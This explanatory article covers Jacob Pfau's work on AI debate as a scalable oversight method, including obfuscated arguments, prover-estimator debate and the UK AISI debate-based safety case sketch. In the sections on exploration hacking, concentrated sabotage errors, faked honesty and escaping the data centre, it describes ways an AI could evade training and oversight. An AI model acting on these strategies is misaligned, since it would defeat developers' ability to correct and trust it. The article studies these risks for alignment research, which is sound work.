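# Jacob Pfau's views on AI debate as a scalable oversight method

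## AI debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Jacob Pfau is an AI alignment researcher who works on scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that human judges cannot efficiently check. One approach is to train AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Pfau has argued, with Geoffrey Irving and others, that this could make the systems honest if certain conditions hold. In 2025 MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, listed him as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and a doctoral student at New York University. According to his CV, he began the doctorate in autumn 2022, after degrees in mathematics, computer science and the philosophy of mind. He has since left AISI's alignment team. He and Irving belong to the founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June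 2026 under the name Sequent. It looks for principled grounds, some of them mathematical, for confidence that very capable AI systems will behave well, and lists debate among its research areas.

### Scalable oversight and the debate game

Developers train language models partly on human judgements. People rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a robot's backflip, they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the judge to notice, so ratings are a poor measure of quality. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example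 of contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every contract a model drafts during training would be too expensive.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes debate as the most widely known of the methods proposed for this situation. In the simplest version, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and developers train each debater to maximise its chance of winning. The two can be copies of a single model, which keeps them equally strong. They choose their own answers, so both may defend the same one. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

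AI debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left open to experiment.

In recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursue only one of them at each round, so a short exchange can give the judge evidence about a question whose full argument is too long to read. That full argument has the shape of a tree. The claim at the top depends on several subclaims, each of those depends on others, and the tree ends in facts that a person can check. If a claim at any level is false, then either one of its subclaims is false or the step from subclaims to claim is faulty, and an opponent who knows where the fault lies will attack there. A debater who defends a falsehood therefore ends up, after a modest number of rounds, defending something the judge can see is false, while a debater who defends a truth can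 survive on whichever branch the opponent picks. Because the opponent had every reason to pick the weakest branch, the one the judge reads is also evidence about the rest.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate debate with an example from code review. One debater, the author, writes a large change to a program, and the other, the reviewer, looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, saying that a library function called there doesn't behave as the author claims. The author cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can now decide the winner by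 looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

### What the early theory proved

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Suppose an AI proposes a solution $x$ and $H$ checks it. The pair can then answer any question of the form "is there an $x$ such that $H(q,x)$ accepts?", which is the class NP. Now let a second AI reply with an objection $y$. The first debater wins if some $x$ withstands every objection:

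$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go belongs to this class. So in theory a weak judge can supervise debaters far more capable than itself.

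One of the paper's examples also shows the weak point. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some $n$-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about $n$ rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test that number for primality, which is easy. But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the error, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues could cite takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ steps, or roughly $10^{30}$ for a 200-bit number.

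The theorem does not account for this computation because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes the same assumption and says that more recent work has concentrated on debate's limitations. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also cannot show which debater is hurt more when both have limited resources.

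The paper's one experiment could not answer the question either. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. But the game was so small that each program could search thousands of continuations before every move, so a lie whose refutation would take too much computation to find had little chance to appear.

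### Obfuscated arguments

Such lies did appear when people played the game. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates between humans over physics problems. They had screened the judges for attentiveness and critical reasoning, and had kept only those who got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would need the debate. Dishonest debaters found a series of tricks and the researchers changed the rules to block them. Some debaters, for instance, used an ambiguous word and settled on its meaning later, when they knew which meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater who has seen nothing after the disputed statement. (With humans, a teammate played the copy.)

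After every change of rules, a dishonest debater could still construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Irving and others had warned years earlier that finding the best play might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create this problem deliberately, in ordinary language, and as far as they could tell for every physics question they were studying.

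They also gave a recipe, which is easiest to follow in logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C, which gives four claims, again with exactly one false. After $d$ rounds there are $2^d$ claims, only one of them false. Alice only has to write out the $d$ splits along the branch that the debate follows. If Bob cannot settle A, B, C and the rest, he can do no better than search all the claims, and after thirty rounds there are about a billion. The honest side can therefore need exponentially more computation than the dishonest one.

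The judge can't simply distrust every argument of this shape, because honest arguments often have it too. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano drew up for a physics problem already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out, and an error in any one of many nodes could have undermined it. Honest and dishonest arguments look nearly the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is very unlikely, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be right, but so does almost every step in the dishonest one. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the bottom of the tree, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They traced the difficulty to the way experts know things. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer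 because of concepts and long experience, and still be unable to write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

The standard example is primality testing. Barnes and Christiano introduced it as a simplification. They did not expect it to defeat a real debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. It still shows the mechanism exactly. The version here is close to the one in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

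1. Let $x$ be the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. The question is whether $x$ is prime. A fast procedure, the Miller-Rabin test, reveals that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the right answer is no.
2. Alice answers yes. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she cuts that stretch of numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of $x$.
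3. Exactly one of her claims is false, the one about the range that holds the smaller prime. Bob knows that a false claim exists. He must now choose the range in which the debate continues.
4. If he chooses any other range, he is disputing a true statement. Alice can be truthful from then on, and she wins.
5. If he chooses correctly, Alice cuts that range into smaller ones and he must choose again, until one candidate is left and the judge divides $x$ by it.

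Bob has no difficulty when $x$ is small. If $x$ is 91, the candidates run from 2 to 9. Alice offers 2–5 and 6–9, and Bob, who can see that 7 divides 91, picks 6–9, then 6–7, then 7. His three choices identify the factor, and winning choices would do the same for a number of any size. So if Bob could reliably win this debate, he could factor $x$, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. RSA encryption relies on this. For a 2,048-bit number, Alice needs only about a thousand halvings to reach a single candidate, while Bob faces roughly $2^{1024}$ candidates. Alice doesn't know the factor either, but she doesn't need to, because she only writes down where each range begins and ends.

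Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model with limited computing power could use clever internal representations to show that an enormous argument was sound by unpacking only small parts of it. They concluded that this hope was too optimistic. They now thought that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough that a wrong conclusion would require many flaws instead of one. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

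### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping recursion. In their protocol, Alice writes out her entire argument as a sequence of steps, each simple enough for a person to judge. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the full argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than $T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. The protocol is called doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

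Obfuscated arguments fail in this model because it assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step, so Bob can read through the argument and find the bad one. To argue that $x$ is prime, Alice would have to write out every trial division, and she could never finish. Because real human judgements vary, the model also requires that small changes in the probabilities of the individual judgements not add up to a large change in the final answer. The more sensitive the answer is to such changes, the more human judgements the protocol needs.

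The drawback is that the argument must be written out in full. In the code-review case, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post about the same line of work, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may solve a problem in a few steps, while the version that a human could follow is as long as the training data. Recursion would reduce the amount of writing. If an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, the full version has a million steps. If Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes about 2,000. But some of the AI-level steps may be questions that neither debater can answer, and then Alice can again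 hide one false answer among many true ones.

The questions that matter most to scalable oversight have human-readable arguments that are too long to write, so for these questions debate still needed a recursive protocol that obfuscation could not defeat. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one, called prover-estimator debate, in 2025. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Pfau co-wrote that spring, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it can support a claim that an AI system is honest.

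## Pfau's case for debate and the conditions it needs

Developers can train a model directly on tasks whose results someone can check. For other tasks, the usual approach is to use the same model and "sort of hope that it works out", as Pfau put it in his April 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. He thought this inadequate even for a model that does not intend to deceive anyone.

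### Between testing and proof

Pfau compared two ways of doing better, more testing and full verification. Developers already test models on collections such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. These cover some of the behaviour that matters, but nobody can list every case in advance. Full verification, which Pfau thought would be hard, is a mathematical proof that a model obeys a specification on every possible input, for instance that it never writes code with a hidden backdoor.

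In his middle course, researchers design a training game and prove that the players are honest at equilibrium, the state in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They then collect experimental evidence that training has reached that state. The experiments only have to show whether a debater could still raise its score, which researchers can study without knowing the right answers. This makes the approach attractive, because they no longer have to measure honesty on questions whose answers nobody knows. Pfau expected this split between proof and experiment to be useful beyond debate, since another oversight method could replace debate and researchers would still have to show that training had converged.

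By mid-2025 Pfau was giving the default approach more credit. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, he wrote that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect usable generalisation from checkable questions to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. Debate's practical relevance would then depend on the resources needed to make that generalisation more reliable. This is a harder standard than correctness, because a developer who already gets decent research advice from ordinary training will use debate only if the added reliability justifies the added training. Pfau did not estimate how much of either debate would add.

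A paper that Pfau co-signed a year later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, weakens the case for relying on generalisation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that models probably write well because people are good judges of writing and developers train on those judgements, rather than because skills learned on checkable tasks spread to loosely defined ones. Models' skill at writing is therefore poor evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Nor can anyone measure generalisation to such tasks directly, because that would require the reliable judgement that is missing. The usable advice that Pfau had in mind may therefore be the kind that people can already assess.

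### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Pfau's talk outlined one built around debate, and the full version followed in May 2025 as the UK AISI sketch. He wrote it with Marie Davidsen Buhl (the lead author), Benjamin Hilton and Irving. It is a sketch because it marks the gaps in the argument, in places with an empty box where evidence should go. It relies mainly on theory about training, whereas earlier sketches for AI systems relied mainly on test results.

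The four authors imagine a language-model agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It is better than people at this work, but not vastly so. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent may use the machines as it likes for a fixed period. In twelve hours, for example, it might do work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The authors exclude questions that involve value judgements because they want a domain where human judges are less systematically biased. A second copy of the model, which cannot run code, advises the developers in conversation and would need a separate safety argument.

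Part of this agent now exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known alignment failures, and their results were scored by public benchmarks or automated audits. Because these tasks had a usable score, the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, which is the kind the sketch is about supervising.

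The argument that the agent is safe consists of four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, so neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
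4. In this setting, errors at the rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers, so the first three claims together put a limit on dishonesty. The fourth claim is needed to turn that limit into a claim about safety.

### Whether training gets there

Developers can tell that training has levelled off when further training brings smaller and smaller gains. That is evidence of a local equilibrium, where small changes of strategy no longer help. The first claim needs a global equilibrium, where large changes would not help either, and the UK AISI authors give little reason to think training reaches one. They note that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium of a suitable game if the game is small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far larger. They also suspect that debate is slow to solve,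 because a model may know something through rules of thumb and need an enormous tree of arguments to spell it out. They guess that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. They do not know how to rule this out.

One reader of UK AISI's forum version doubted that the levelling-off would be visible, expecting debaters to keep improving as long as training continued. If so, developers would need another way to know how much skill is enough.

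In 2026, Pfau and his co-founders at Resolution accepted that this claim was important. They wrote that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them. They said they aim for proofs that hold under stated assumptions about training, rather than guarantees for neural networks, and for experiments that bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. So the theoretical half of Pfau's middle course depends on those assumptions, and the experiments have to establish more than his talk suggested.

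### The computation that debate is meant to speed up

The second claim is hard to support because developers would need to show that the model's answers are correct, and they are using debate because they cannot check those answers. The UK AISI researchers compare debate with a hypothetical computation, M, which would write out the whole tree of arguments, with every way of splitting every claim, and ask a simulated human judge to rule at every end point. M would be too large for anyone to run. Even if each claim had only one breakdown, into ten subclaims, a tree six levels deep would have a million end points. The researchers compare a recursive debate, which follows a single path through the tree, to one game of Go between strong players, which is evidence about who plays better even though it leaves almost every possible game unplayed.

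The claim now has two parts. Debate at equilibrium must give nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers must be mostly true. Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part, because M would search every branch and find the flaw that the debaters miss. The argument relied on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, to deal with them. The second part must also hold under small disturbances, since training only gets close to an equilibrium. This is the stability condition, and its evidence box is empty. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving divided the problem in the same way. He added that systematically biased judges could make M itself unsafe, in which case imitating M well would not help.

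The authors have doubts about whether M finds the truth. Some true statements may have no convincing deductive argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano had already encountered with expert knowledge. The authors think this is especially likely in AI research, which relies heavily on researchers' taste. If they are right, debate will answer fewer of the questions the imaginary agent is meant to answer.

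They worry more about false statements that do have convincing arguments, because a debater can change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next. As an invented example, suppose a debater argues that a team can stop reviewing code by hand because its automatic checker is reliable. In one branch, the debater argues that the checker is reliable, meaning that it gives the same verdict every time. In another, the debater argues that a reliable checker makes review unnecessary, and there "reliable" means that it catches nearly every bug. A judge who sees only the end point of one branch will find nothing wrong there, so M accepts a conclusion that may be false. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano used against this trick, but the authors hope that a later protocol can combine the two.

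Readers of UK AISI's forum version made the same point. One thought it very unclear whether even the idealised debate would find the truth in the cases that matter. Another doubted that debate could come close to proving the right answer to an important question, such as whether to deploy the next version of an AI system, because the answer depends on how a complicated world will respond.

### Errors in deployment

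A model that seemed honest in training may behave differently in deployment, either because it meets unfamiliar situations or because it was only pretending. Under the third claim, training therefore continues during deployment. The developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action of the deployed agent, and they regularly retrain the model on the results. This keeps the model under the same pressure to be truthful, and the developers don't have to show that it has come to value honesty.

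This works only in what Paul Christiano called a low-stakes setting, one in which a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, and $k$ the delay before retraining. Stakes are low if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. If the training signal were perfect, the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, would grow no faster than $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. The signal from debate is wrong in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases, which adds a second term:

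$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T)$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the average loss per decision. The first term shrinks towards zero as the agent makes more decisions, but the second stays at about $\rho\varepsilon'$. Online training therefore does not remove the errors that debate misses, so the method needs a setting where those errors are tolerable.

The fourth claim addresses whether it can. Here the UK AISI authors treat every remaining error as if a hostile and competent model had chosen it. They name three ways the agent could do serious harm: sending back false research, smuggling out malicious code or escaping from the data centre. They work out only the first. Sabotaging research, for example by faking data or hiding bugs, should take some minimum number of bad actions, $Z$, because the developers also put the finished paper through repeated debates and use it only if it passes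 every one. The authors then want to show that the agent cannot fit $Z$ bad actions into a single run.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the sketch. Suppose a run consists of 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. A run would then contain 2 errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about 6 in 100 trillion.

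Now suppose the model concentrates its errors in one run, making none in nine runs and 20 in the tenth. It has still made 20 errors in 20,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1%, but it has sabotaged one run in ten. This is the worst case for that error rate, because an average of 2 errors per run allows at most a tenth of runs to contain 20. The limit on the error rate therefore guarantees only that the chance of sabotage is at most 10%. The much lower figure of 6 in 100 trillion depends on the assumption that errors are independent.

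Resetting the data centre would not stop a model from doing this, because the model needs no memory of earlier runs. It could save its errors for a type of question that comes up a tenth of the time. Online training would help if debate caught some of the 20 errors early enough for the developers to correct the model before it finished. But in the worst case that the authors assume, debate does not catch these errors. They propose to calculate the risk from probability distributions over the error rate, the number of actions and $Z$, and they warn that errors could add up across runs if the runs can coordinate. Errors could also bunch within a single run, which the calculation covers only if it allows for a model whose error rate is far higher on some runs than on others. To support the fourth claim, the developers therefore need a limit on how errors cluster as well as on how common they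 are.

Buhl, the lead author, conceded much of this. Writing on the forum as Marie_DB, she agreed that the low-stakes claim was "the weakest part" of the sketch. Her main concern was that the set-up might not hold if the model persuaded people to relax the rules, or if the agent tampered with its own online training inside the data centre. The authors had spent less time on this claim because they meant it as a stopgap until they could address high-stakes settings. She still expected a period in which other safeguards could handle those problems while debate caught subtler sabotage.

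Errors can also cluster when no model is trying to cause harm. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Buhl, Pfau and Irving, imagine ten papers by an AI agent, each offering evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they all fail, and a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The harm then happens outside the data centre, when the company relies on those papers to deploy a stronger model. This counts against the sketch's most hopeful suggestion, that careful developers could treat early advanced systems as low-stakes and use them for alignment research. That research may be the hardest kind of work to keep low-stakes, because people act on its conclusions before they can find out whether they are true.

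### The authors' verdict, and high-stakes settings

The UK AISI authors say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and in the forum version they add that they are not confident its flaws can be fixed. They see debate as one of several arguments, to be combined with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. A few flawed arguments could together make a decent case if their flaws were independent, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that flaws in alignment research usually are.

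The argument does not carry over to high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions can cause a disaster. The fourth claim is false there by definition, and the third fails because online training corrects a model after it has acted. A model that had faked honesty throughout training could wait for one important opportunity, and retraining would come too late. The authors expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to operate in such settings.

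They offer two ideas for extending the argument. The first is to debate possible actions before the model takes any of them. The error rate would then apply to candidate actions, and generating many candidates could reduce the expected loss further, but they say this would not fully repair the fourth claim. The second is that methods developed for the first two claims might also help in high-stakes settings. For instance, a technique for finding the situations in which a model would misbehave could let developers train on those situations in advance. They also think it plausible, without giving evidence, that human judges make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would leave mostly harmless errors.

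### Criticism from safety engineering

Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars long before AI researchers adopted them, and some of them think the AI versions have lost what made the originals useful. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a document that engineers start when they design a system and keep until it goes out of service. The engineers identify the hazards, remove each one or reduce its risk, record the remaining risk, and make a named person responsible for accepting it. Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases only justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and testing is only one step. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

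They cite the debate sketch only in passing, and their main criticism does not fit it well. The sketch's first two claims concern how developers train the model, and the third concerns how they continue to train it while it is in use. Its argument for safety is not based on testers failing to find a fault.

The complaint about hazards fits the sketch better. Hazards appear only under the fourth claim, where the sketch lists three threats, works out one of them, and notes that threat modelling with experts should confirm that there are no others. Apart from suggesting regular external checks, the sketch also includes little about the people who must keep the data centre offline, reset it after each run and leave the online training switched on. Buhl's main worry about the fourth claim was that this set-up would not stay in place. Safety engineers have long experience with such failures, and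 the sketch makes little use of it.

But hazard analysis would not fill the larger gaps. Developers can use it to establish that false research results are dangerous, but it does not give them a way to reward true results when they cannot tell which results are true. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI.

The sketch's authors do not appear to have replied. UK AISI does describe, in general terms, a safety case that a developer revises throughout development and that engineers consult for decisions such as whether to train a model to refuse certain requests. That is close to what Feakins and colleagues want, but the debate sketch does not take this form.

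Another proposal from safety assurance would test the sketch's weakest point, the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want developers to list the simplifications in a safety argument and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. In the example of the 2,000-action run, dropping the independence assumption raises the possible chance of sabotage by a factor of more than a trillion.

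## Whether prover-estimator debate solves the obfuscation problem

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If Alice hides one false subclaim among a hundred and neither of them can tell which it is, Bob can give each a 1% chance of being false. Alice knows each of his estimates is slightly off, but she can't find the subclaim he is badly wrong about.

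### How a debate runs

In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability then produces a yes or a no. If it matches Alice's answer, she receives a small starting reward.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
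3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. Bob assigns probabilities to them, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. A second random draw, using these probabilities, marks each subclaim true or false. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as "most of them must be true", turns the marks into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the claim. If Alice bet "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, times the stake for that round. If she bet "too high", the sign is reversed. Bob loses whatever she gains.
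5. Alice picks one subclaim, and Bob's probability for it is the one she bets on in the next round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob assigns a claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims together imply only 60%. On average, Alice gains 0.3 times the stake if she bet "too high" and loses the same amount if she bet "too low". She profits only when she can predict the direction of his error.

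The stake grows by a fixed ratio each round. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified account from June 2025, Alice wins or loses the whole stake. With a ratio of 10, a third-round reward of 1,000 outweighs the combined 110 from the first two rounds, so the earlier results don't matter. The corrected paper keeps the growing stakes but multiplies each one by the size of Bob's error. A large stake on a tiny error may be worth very little, so the growth alone does not guarantee that an honest Alice comes out ahead.

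### Why honesty pays

Completeness means that an honest Alice earns at least some minimum reward on average, whatever Bob does. The proof traces the effects of a lie by Bob down the tree. Suppose the claim is true, the starting reward is 1 and the stakes are 10, 100 and 1,000. If Bob says 50% when he should say 100%, he halves Alice's expected starting reward and gains 0.5. If he then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict his 50%, and he loses 5.

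To avoid that, he must understate the subclaims too. Assume that an error in the subclaims can grow at most tenfold when it carries over to the claim. At least one subclaim must then be off by 5 percentage points, and Alice, who knows the right answers, picks the worst one. If Bob turns honest in the next round, at a stake of 100, he again loses 5. If he holds out until the human judge decides, the error may have shrunk to half a percentage point, but the stake is 1,000, so he still loses 5. Delay doesn't help him because the stake grows at least as fast as the error shrinks.

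The assumption about tenfold growth is the stability condition. The corrected paper calls a split $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the subclaims' probabilities change the claim's probability by at most $\rho\varepsilon$, and it sets the ratio between stakes to $\rho$. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

For soundness, the authors fix Alice's strategy and show that some Bob can hold down her earnings. His probabilities don't have to be accurate. They only have to be such that Alice, with the computation available to her, cannot tell them from the truth. The proof starts with a Bob who treats all answers as equally likely. Whenever some test that Alice could compute would expose a difference from the truth, it adjusts his probabilities to remove the difference. A standard theorem about online gradient descent, the method behind these adjustments,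 limits how many are needed. The finished Bob is therefore not much more complex than Alice. If the final stake is 1 and there are $d$ rounds before the human judgement, Alice's average payoff $V$ obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ shrinks as Bob gets more computation. An Alice who is always honest earns about $1/\rho^{d+1}$, and one who answers a fifth of the questions wrongly earns about a fifth less. The equilibrium result follows from the two halves. If stability and Alice's ability to answer each hold on all but 1% of questions, and the players are close enough to equilibrium, she gets fewer than 5% of the questions wrong.

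The proof has practical weaknesses. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training may not find him, and nobody can run the procedure that constructs him because every adjustment compares him with the truth. The bound on his size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, and for ten subclaims it contains a factor of more than a million. The reward for honesty is also small. In the example with stakes of 10, 100 and 1,000, it is a thousandth of the largest stake, which may be hard to detect in noisy training.

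### Stable and unstable arguments

Stability depends on how an argument combines its parts. A majority vote over three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to be right, is right 97.2% of the time. If an argument needs all ten of its independent steps to hold, the probability that it holds falls from 90% to 82% when the probability of each step drops from 99% to 98%.

The corrected definition allows Bob's errors to be correlated in whatever way does the most damage, instead of assuming they are independent. Three pieces of evidence that are each right 90% of the time can then produce a wrong majority 15% of the time, if exactly two are wrong whenever any is. This is the worst case for a vote of three, and it multiplies the error rate by 1.5. For the chain of ten the factor is 10, because steps that are each wrong 1% of the time, but never at the same time, break the chain 10% of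 the time. The protocol can handle such a chain if the ratio between stakes is also 10, but the minimum reward for honesty then falls by a factor of 10 with each further round, instead of by a third.

If the argument is less stable than the ratio allows, Bob can profit from lying to an honest Alice. Suppose a claim depends on 100 subclaims, each of which depends on 100 more, with the same stakes as before. Bob puts the claim at 50% and spreads the doubt evenly, so his estimate is off by only half a percentage point on each subclaim and by 0.005 of a point on each one at the next level. He gains 0.5 at the start and loses only 0.05 when the human judge exposes him at a stake of 1,000. Training would then push Alice away from a correct argument.

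### The error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed the theorem with the new definition.

The old definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier ones, and it covered only cases where all of these were close to the truth. Suppose three pieces of evidence are all sound, but Bob says that the first has a 10% chance of being false and that, if it is, the other two are false as well. He therefore gives each piece a 90% chance of being true overall, which is only a little off. But if the first is false, he gives the second a 0% chance of being true, when it should be 100%, so the old definition put no limit on the damage to the conclusion. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, the 90% figures,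 and limits the damage however the errors might coincide.

The old definition also required errors to shrink at every step. A majority vote cannot guarantee this when errors can coincide. If all the pieces of evidence fail together 10% of the time, the vote fails 10% of the time too. The corrected theorem lets errors grow but gives a smaller reward for honesty.

So for about a year, the published proof supported neither the 2025 post's claim that the protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium nor the part of the UK AISI safety case that relied on the protocol. The corrected theorem supports both, but developers now have to show that errors grow slowly even when they coincide in the worst way. The mistake affected only completeness, because soundness does not use stability. It left open whether an honest Alice would earn her reward, but gave no reason to think that a dishonest Alice would.

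### Barnes and Pfau on what the protocol solves

Brown-Cohen and Irving described stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety, because debate may fail to reward unstable arguments but still doesn't reward dishonest ones. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had reported the obfuscation problem in 2020, commented that the technical work impressed her but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change the title, but the corrected version still has it. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment.

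Pfau asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that she might already know that obfuscated arguments should threaten only completeness, in which case he still expected the result to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think the proof that a small Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. In her 2020 post, she had asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and had never denied that one could get soundness by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in that post.

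The examples support her point. Her honest but fragile physics arguments would get little reward under prover-estimator debate unless Alice could rebuild them from separate lines of evidence. In the primality example, the protocol stops Alice from being rewarded for passing off a composite number as prime. But it also gives her little reward for the same list of ranges when the number is prime, so she would need a different argument, such as the Miller-Rabin test. Pfau still had a point about everyone else. Earlier recursive protocols could reward obfuscation, so training might have taught it. A protocol that doesn't reward obfuscation is safer, even if some honest arguments lose their reward too.

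Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to build for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have found more stable arguments with better tactics. The second reason was that someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if one existed.

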